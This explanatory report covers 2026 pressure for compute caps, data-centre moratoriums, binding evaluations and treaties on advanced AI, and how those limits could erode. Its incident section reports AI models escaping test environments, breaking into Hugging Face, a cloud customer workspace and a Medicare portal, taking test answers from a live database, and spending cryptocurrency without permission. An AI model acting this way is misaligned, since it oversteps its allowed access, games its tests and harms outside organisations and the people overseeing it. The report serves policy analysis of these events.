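# Political pressure for compute caps, binding evaluations and treaties on advanced AI

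## What makes a limit on AI hard, and why demand for such limits grew in 2026

Governments have mostly left the safety of advanced AI to the companies that build it. During 2026, legislators, campaigners, AI workers and some of the companies pressed for limits that a developer could not waive. They proposed caps on the computation used to train a model, tests that a model must pass by law, bans and pauses, and treaties under which rival states would check on one another. The strong form of each proposal is a *hard guardrail*, meaning a limit in law or treaty, with a defined trigger, that can stop a developer from building or releasing a system.

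### How developers train, run and test a model

The systems at issue are general-purpose models that write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nobody programs these abilities line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. In training, the network works through a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The result is a very large file of numbers. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called *inference*.

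*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need almost 16,000 years for that, while 100,000 such chips running nonstop at full speed would need about 58 days. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. But training compute is only a rough guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to refinements after the initial training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

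A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as AI advances. *Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though bills and draft treaties vary in how they word the definition. Developers and outside testers run *capability evaluations* to learn what a new model can do, especially whether it could cause serious harm. For example, a tester might have the model try to break into a simulated company network. Testers often switch off the public product's safeguards to find the upper limit of the model's ability. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

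### Three questions that identify a hard guardrail

A limit on AI is a hard guardrail if someone other than the developer sets it, it defines its trigger in advance, and it can result in a stop. Many rules that people call AI regulation don't qualify because they could never stop anything.

| Instrument | Does an outsider set the limit? | Does the rule define the trigger in advance? | Can the result be a stop? | Hard guardrail? |
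|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | No | Often | Yes, while the company keeps to it | No |
| Duty to publish a safety plan | No; the law requires a plan, and the company writes it | For publication only | No | No |
| Legal liability after harm | Yes | Only in general terms | Rarely, and after the harm | No |
| Licence required before release | Yes | Yes, if the law states the criteria | Yes | Yes, if the law states the criteria |

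A company can rewrite its own voluntary policy, even one that looks very like a hard guardrail, and the temptation is greatest when a rival is about to release something better. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Some policies take an "if-then" form, in which the company commits to holding back a model that shows a certain dangerous ability until stronger safeguards are ready.

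If a company must publish its safety plan, outsiders can see such rewriting. But the company still decides what the plan says, so it can comply by publishing a lax plan on time.

Liability works through deterrence, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. The prospect of a ruinous judgment might change its conduct more than a weak licence would. But the company still decides whether to go ahead, and a court usually judges whether it took enough care only after somebody has been hurt. Liability also adds no further deterrence once the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

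The licence counts as a hard limit only if the authority can refuse it to a developer who has filed the paperwork, and only for reasons the developer can know beforehand. A licence for release also doesn't restrict training or internal use, which turned out to matter in 2026. A hard limit is not necessarily strict or wise. A compute ceiling far above anything a company plans to build would pass all three questions but have no effect.

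### Why a government might want a stop in advance

Most products reach the market without anyone's permission, and courts and regulators deal with failures afterwards. That works when the failures are small enough to repair, but some of the harms that worry AI researchers are too large or permanent for that. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, so compensation would come too late to help. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones.

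Competition is another reason. Suppose two companies would each prefer to spend six more months testing if the other does the same. A company that waits alone loses customers and investors, and its rival still releases a less tested model, so waiting adds little safety. Both therefore release early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies this reasoning to the leading AI companies, whose employees cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. A law that binds both companies removes this disadvantage, but a US statute does not bind a developer in China, which is why many supporters of hard limits also want a treaty.

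The basic objection to stopping a model is that it means giving up certain benefits, such as help with medical research, education and ordinary work, to avoid an uncertain danger. Let *p* be the amount by which a stop lowers the probability of a disaster, *H* the loss if the disaster happens, and *B* the value of what people forgo because of the stop. On average, the stop is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. If the loss from the disaster would be a thousand times the loss from the delay, the stop is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

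Opponents have good answers to this arithmetic. Nobody can measure *p*, and anyone who makes *H* large enough can justify stopping almost anything. Delay also causes irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. A stop may barely lower the probability if the work moves to another country. Supporters reply that not knowing *p* is a reason to wait and learn, at least where a mistake would be permanent. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed.

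The objection has political weight because so much money is at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. That figure measures how many people would feel a slowdown, not how much it would cost.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Until 2026, the argument for stopping a model in advance relied heavily on forecasts, theory and laboratory studies, but that year events added to the evidence. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

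On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's live database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and shut down one of the models involved, a research prototype that it had never planned to release.

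Eight days later, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) confirmed that the agents had also reached a second company, Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm in New York. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Modal's technology chief said that the agents had used one customer's publicly accessible workspace but had not compromised Modal's own platform. OpenAI's own technical report in August was more damaging to the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27.

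OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

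In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 19, a month before the Hugging Face disclosure. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had the incident on record by August 12 and notified the responsible agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, but called the manner of the notification "unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce and ordered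 a rapid review, and the affair strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

By mid-October OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company had found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

The known damage was modest and nowhere near the catastrophes that supporters of hard limits have in mind. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and the newest of the three models stopped once evidence emerged that its target was real. If that is right, the remedy is better containment, and a legal power to stop development would add little. This explanation fits OpenAI's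 case less well, because the test environment had no direct route to the internet and the models found a way out anyway.

The incidents weaken the assumption that a developer will know promptly what its own systems have done. They also expose a gap in the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, so the public depended on what companies chose to disclose. A licence for release would also have missed the OpenAI prototype, which the company never meant to release. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work, but each remained free to decide when to resume. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced a pause in training.

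### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for his employer.

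According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He added that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon, who had worked under this pressure himself, was making the competition argument for a hard guardrail.

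The reply from inside Anthropic may have carried more weight than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The percentage is one person's judgment and has no experimental basis, but Hubinger was in a position to know whether the company had a plan.

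Coxon thought the summer's breaches had made agreements between US companies to slow down "more viable". He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might eventually be necessary (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already gone further. Five days before Coxon resigned, and two months before the midterm elections, they unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

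## Caps on training compute

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, so officials must judge a training run before they see the result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. They propose limiting the amount of computation instead, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer has to decide beforehand how many chips to use and for how long, and an inspector can compare the total with a legal limit.

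*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to count operations. Tests find only the dangerous abilities that someone thought to test for, but a compute limit also holds back models with dangers nobody has imagined, along with some harmless models.

A *compute cap* is an amount of training compute above which nobody may train a model, whatever other requirements the developer meets. The best-known compute figures that governments have written into rules are *compute thresholds*, amounts above which some duty begins. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers could cross either threshold if they met the duties attached to it.

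### Estimating the size of a training run

Two rough formulas give the compute in a run. One starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Computing hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, and an *H100-equivalent* is any amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100. The chip is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. It runs faster with 8-bit numbers, but spends part of its time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that do useful work half the time, or about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen such chips running for a week (604,800 seconds) perform 16 × 10^15 × 604,800 operations, or about 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as much computation, which would take 16 chips almost two years or 1,600 chips a week.

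The other formula starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and the formula includes only those. A model that uses 40 billion parameters on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6×10^24 FLOP, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of 3×10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

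An inspector can check the estimate based on chip use against the one based on model and dataset size. Suppose a developer declares a model and dataset that account for 10^24 FLOP, but its chips were busy long enough to perform 10^25. The developer then has to explain the other nine-tenths. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since the estimate based on model and dataset size leaves out failed experiments and the compute other models used to generate training data.

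### Limits on runs, speed, chips and buildings

A cap on the size of a single training run most directly addresses what worries its supporters, but enforcing it requires finding out how the chips were used. From outside, a data centre used for a month to train a giant model can look much like one running a model to answer customers' questions.

Speed is easier to check because an inspector can work it out from the number and type of chips. The 2023 executive order also had a speed threshold. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the US law firm Fenwick, the order imposed reporting duties on single data centres with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s, at 10^15 useful operations per second each. However, a speed limit restrains only developers who are in a hurry, because others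 can train for longer. A cluster working at 10^19 FLOP/s performs about 3×10^26 operations in each year it runs. Fenwick also points out that developers are learning to spread training over several sites, each of which can stay below the limit.

A government can instead limit the number of chips outside monitored sites. Owners may then have as many chips as they like, provided inspectors can monitor nearly all of them. This limit mainly helps enforce a cap on training runs, which a developer could otherwise exceed in a warehouse unknown to inspectors.

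A limit on unmonitored chips can be set as a number or as a share of the total. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China, aims for each country to be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are in audited sites. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data that attribute 1.12 million advanced AI chips to China. If 1.5% of these were outside audited sites, about 16,800 chips would be unmonitored. If each matched the performance of an H100, they could perform 10^24 operations in under 17 hours.

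A halt on building data centres is the bluntest of these limits, since it restricts the supply of compute for every purpose.

### The draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The institute wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. The treaty would ban anyone in a member state from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs in less than three hours.

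Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, while smaller runs would not. Before starting, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list. Officials could pause a run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

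The draft also sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. The authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. Anyone can download these three, so no treaty could withdraw every copy. Preventing large changes to them is more practical, because such changes require many chips. Companies could also keep running their existing private models. The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below what states already possess, although that treaty required navies to scrap ships and the draft would let all existing models stay in use.

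Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. The authors set the caps low mainly because they think a cap that is too high could lead to everyone's death, whereas one that is too low would deprive the world of some useful models for a while. They also want a margin for algorithmic progress, since a training run of 10^24 FLOP will probably produce a more capable model in a few years than it does today. And they want to stop before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run, because once one existed, governments would also have to police inference, which is more intrusive.

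The proposal would require any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week, but models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Reaching the training cap would take two years. Searching for smaller groups of chips would be very difficult, although the authors accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100s.

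Splitting up the chips doesn't evade the rule, because the draft treats chips that work on a task together as a single group. If ten friends each kept 16 H100s at home and linked them over the internet to train one model, each home would be within the limit, but the group of 160 would exceed it. Used efficiently, the 160 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks, though slow home connections make that hard.

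Training split across several runs is harder to deal with. Because the caps apply to each run, a developer could put an existing model through ten further runs of 9×10^22 FLOP, each below the limit, and perform nine times the computation permitted for a single run. Inspectors could refuse permission for such a series, but a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would need no approval unless the technical body decided to treat them all as one.

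Critics can fairly object that people have used models far above 10^24 FLOP for years without a catastrophe. On that evidence, a cap at today's level would be safe enough and much less burdensome. The authors answer that algorithmic progress may make a limit that is safe with today's methods unsafe later. That justifies some margin but doesn't settle how much. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will find a limit several hundred times below the frontier hard to justify. The authors call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

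A cap on new training would not have affected the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because they had already been trained enough to do it. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could change this. A government that adopted the same caps now would leave much stronger models in use than it would have in 2025.

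### Other proposed caps

Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same cap on training but a stricter one on speed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the proposals. The last column below assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

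| Proposal | Cap on training | Oversight begins at | Cap on speed | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach the training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents in one group | None | 2.8 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | None | 28 hours |
| Miotti and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 116 days |
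| Aguirre in Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s when running a model | 116 days |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than the table suggests. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit. The earlier paper mentions it only as an example, often cited in regulatory proposals, of an initial ceiling above which a developer would face closer scrutiny. On that reading, it is a threshold that a developer could cross.

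Aguirre set his cap at 10^27 FLOP because that was larger than any training run at the time. He wanted a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent less extreme systems that could still do great damage, and he relies on licences and legal liability for those. Scher and colleagues don't trust regulators to tell a safe system from a dangerous one near the frontier, so they rely mainly on the cap.

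His speed limit is also unusual because it applies to inference. A model that thinks very fast, or a large group of models working together, might be dangerous even if training stayed within the cap. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 100,000 H100s to work on one system's output. It is hard to decide what counts as one system. A chatbot that serves millions of people runs in many separate copies, which would presumably count separately. Ten thousand agents that divide up a project and share their results look more like a single system, and a company could dispute where the boundary lies.

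In Miotti and colleagues' plan, the limit on computing speed may matter more than the cap on total training compute. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Unless a developer could combine several clusters, it would stop long before it reached the cap because training would take too long.

The proposals also differ in which compute they count. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre adds the compute for any later training to that of the original model, which prevents a developer from staying under the cap through a series of small runs. He treats *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, the same way. If a 10^26 FLOP teacher model is used to train a student with 10^24 FLOP, the student counts as slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues define training as any process that adjusts a model's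 parameters, so the teacher's compute would not obviously count towards the student's total.

Aguirre's rules leave out discarded trial models, which is a large exemption. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a big run. A company could therefore keep its final model under a cap and still use far more compute working out how to train it.

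### Where the frontier models of 2026 fall

Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's estimates, used 500 times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow and half of what Aguirre and Miotti would allow. Its predecessor, Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Some developers don't report their training compute, so larger runs may exist that outsiders cannot estimate. A developer that kept up the recent rate of growth would have passed 10^27 FLOP within half a year of Grok 4.

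The hardware for a 10^27 FLOP training run exists. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second on the same model, the run would take 17 days. A cap that was well above the frontier when Aguirre proposed it would now restrict what companies can do.

A cap on training compute might not stop the most capable models. Transformer notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A low cap would have stopped all three, but one set just below Grok 4's training compute might have stopped only the model that gained least from its size.

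The number of models also affects how much work a limit creates. Epoch AI's central projection, from May 2025, is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If either level were a regulatory threshold, officials would have to supervise the developers of every model above it. A cap would spare them that work by prohibiting those models, but they would still have to supervise training below the cap. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Scher and colleagues would require approval from 10^22 FLOP, with inspectors from two countries present at each site.

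### Stopping the construction of data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders tried to limit the supply of compute several months before he proposed to outlaw superintelligence. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. It would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in its economic gains, and that AI did not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

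When this halt would start is much clearer than when it would end, because the announcement gives no test for whether AI is "safe and effective" and doesn't name who would decide. Most of the conditions also have little to do with dangerous models, which makes the moratorium badly matched to its purpose as a safety measure. If developers solved every safety problem but electricity bills kept rising, the moratorium would continue. The broader conditions may help the legislation politically, since people who care about their electricity bills can support it alongside people who fear extinction.

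The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. Without such a clause, chips that American companies could no longer install at home would go to data centres abroad. Very few countries could meet the conditions soon, so the clause might amount to a near-total export ban. The clause's effect would depend on whether "exports" included chips designed by American companies but made in Taiwan and shipped directly to a third country.

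A construction halt would leave existing data centres running, and they already hold enough chips to train models larger than any known today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. After a halt, these leading developers could outbid other users for the rest. A company could also train a larger model by moving chips from customer service to training, since the moratorium sets no limit on any single training run.

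Capacity would also keep growing if owners could replace old chips in existing buildings, because each new chip does more than the one it replaces. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that unit shipments of Broadcom's TPUs, a rival type of AI chip, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled. Power and cooling still limit how many chips a building can hold.

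Even so, a halt on building data centres could slow AI more than a high cap on training compute. It would affect experiments and inference as well as the final training run, and its effect would grow with time. Epoch AI finds that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that growth is steady, the world's total stock of compute doubles about as fast, so a worldwide halt of nine months would leave companies with roughly half the compute they would otherwise have had. A halt only in the United States would slow AI less. Either halt would also delay data centres meant for hospitals or scientific research, which a cap on large training runs would not affect.

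By March, according to Sanders' office, more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums of their own and 12 states were considering statewide ones. These can protect residents from noise, water shortages and higher bills. They do much less to limit AI, because a company that one county turns away can build in another.

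## Whether a compute cap still works as methods improve

The case for a cap on training compute comes down to three steps:

1. Building a dangerous model takes a very large amount of training compute.
2. Computation on that scale takes thousands of chips working together, which inspectors can find and monitor.
3. A government that limits training compute can therefore keep anyone from building a dangerous model.

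Whether the two premises hold depends on the methods developers have at the time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) restates them as conditions that must hold for as long as the cap lasts. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that someone can train below the cap must be harmless. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap, so this list of ways a cap could fail comes from a supporter of the cap.

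The main threat to a compute cap is *algorithmic progress*, improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Finke (2026) accepts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the size of today's training runs would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained within it.

### How fast methods improve

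Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a government caps training at 10^24 FLOP today. At the low rate, a run at the cap two years from now would match a run of 9×10^24 FLOP with today's methods (3 × 3 = 9), still far below the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. At the high rate, it would match 3.6×10^27 FLOP (60 × 60 = 3,600), about seven times Grok 4. A developer who obeyed the cap would match Grok 4 after more than five and a half years at the low rate and about 18 months at the high rate.

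Researchers estimate these rates in two ways. The direct way is to pick a score on a set of tests, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the compute falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese models Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are an example. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the reduction would be about 40-fold.

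Scher repeated the exercise at a dozen levels of capability, and the results ranged from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another, with a median of 16×. The well-known 60× figure is an average that he weighted by his own judgment, and he expects a lower rate of about 20×, with a range from 2× to 200×. The top of Barnett's range is therefore weakly supported. But a commenter who criticized the method still expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall about 13-fold in a year, from 3.8×10^24 FLOP to 3×10^23. That would take the required compute from well above the draft treaty's cap to well below it.

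The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, date and capability. Anson Ho and colleagues got the 3× figure this way in 2024, using language models going back to 2012. Ho, Denain and colleagues later got 6× in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5× from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. These statistical models need strong assumptions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that one of his papers treated every company's methods as equally good at any given date, which is plainly false, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. His best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

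| Estimate | Basis | Fall in compute needed, per year | Run with today's methods that a 10^24 FLOP run would match in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, initial training only | 3× | 9×10^24 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 1.2×10^25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model | 6× | 3.6×10^25 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 10^26 |
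| Scher, median | Direct comparison | 16× | 2.6×10^26 |
| Scher, weighted average | Direct comparison | 60× | 3.6×10^27 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3× figure leaves out everything developers do after the initial training, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. The direct method measures how little compute a follower needs to match an existing model. Followers have an easier task than the leader did, because they know it is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs.

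This affects how to read the last column. A high rate is a reasonable guide to how soon someone could match today's best models under a cap, but a poor guide to how soon someone could surpass them, because there would be no leader to copy. Nobody is known to have trained a model with 3.6×10^27 FLOP, so the bottom row is an extrapolation. The high rates matter more if today's best models are already close to dangerous, and the low rates deserve more weight if the danger is much further off.

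There is also some evidence that a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and found that the advantage of the new methods grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. So some of the apparent progress from new ideas may come from applying a few old ones at ever larger scale, which a cap would stop. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's cap.

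Testing research ideas also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing power than eight H100s. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so much of this work could continue undetected.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

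A government can respond to better methods by lowering the cap. To hold capability steady for two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 if methods improved 3× a year, and to less than 3×10^20 if they improved 60× a year. Sixteen H100s can perform 3×10^20 FLOP in under five hours. The cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's oversight begins, after about four years at 3× a year, two years at 10× and just over one year at 60×. After that, inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that ordinary laboratories and small firms own. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a "breakdown point", where the training run is too small for anyone to police.

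Lowering the cap therefore gains time, but the amount depends on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. That is why Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. Some are already used in other industries, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and full-time inspectors inside companies, like those at American nuclear power plants. Others include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors, sting operations and official review of papers before publication.

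A research ban would heavily restrict scientific freedom. Scher expects that penalties could include prison, and he leaves open which research to forbid, though that choice determines how many people the rules would affect. A method that makes training cheaper for a chatbot may do the same for a model that designs drugs, and its inventor may not know which use will matter more. A ban could still slow research because the group that can advance the frontier is small, perhaps tens of thousands of people, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a secret researcher would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

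A person could accept a limit on giant data centres, which affects a few companies that own very expensive machines, and still reject restrictions on research, which let officials decide what a graduate student may publish. If a compute cap can't last without restrictions on research, its supporters have to defend both.

### Longer inference, scattered training and copying

A cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute used to run a model afterwards. Longer inference makes models more capable, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a model trained below the cap might become dangerous if someone let it work on a problem for long enough. Barnett replies that this may take so much computing power that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. If smaller clusters were enough, governments would have to monitor inference too, which is far harder because a frontier model that may need 10,000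 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own machines. Decentralised training leaves a regulator with no single operator to order to stop. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and if the technique keeps scaling, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The second premise of the argument for a cap would then no longer hold, even if dangerous models still needed enormous amounts of compute.

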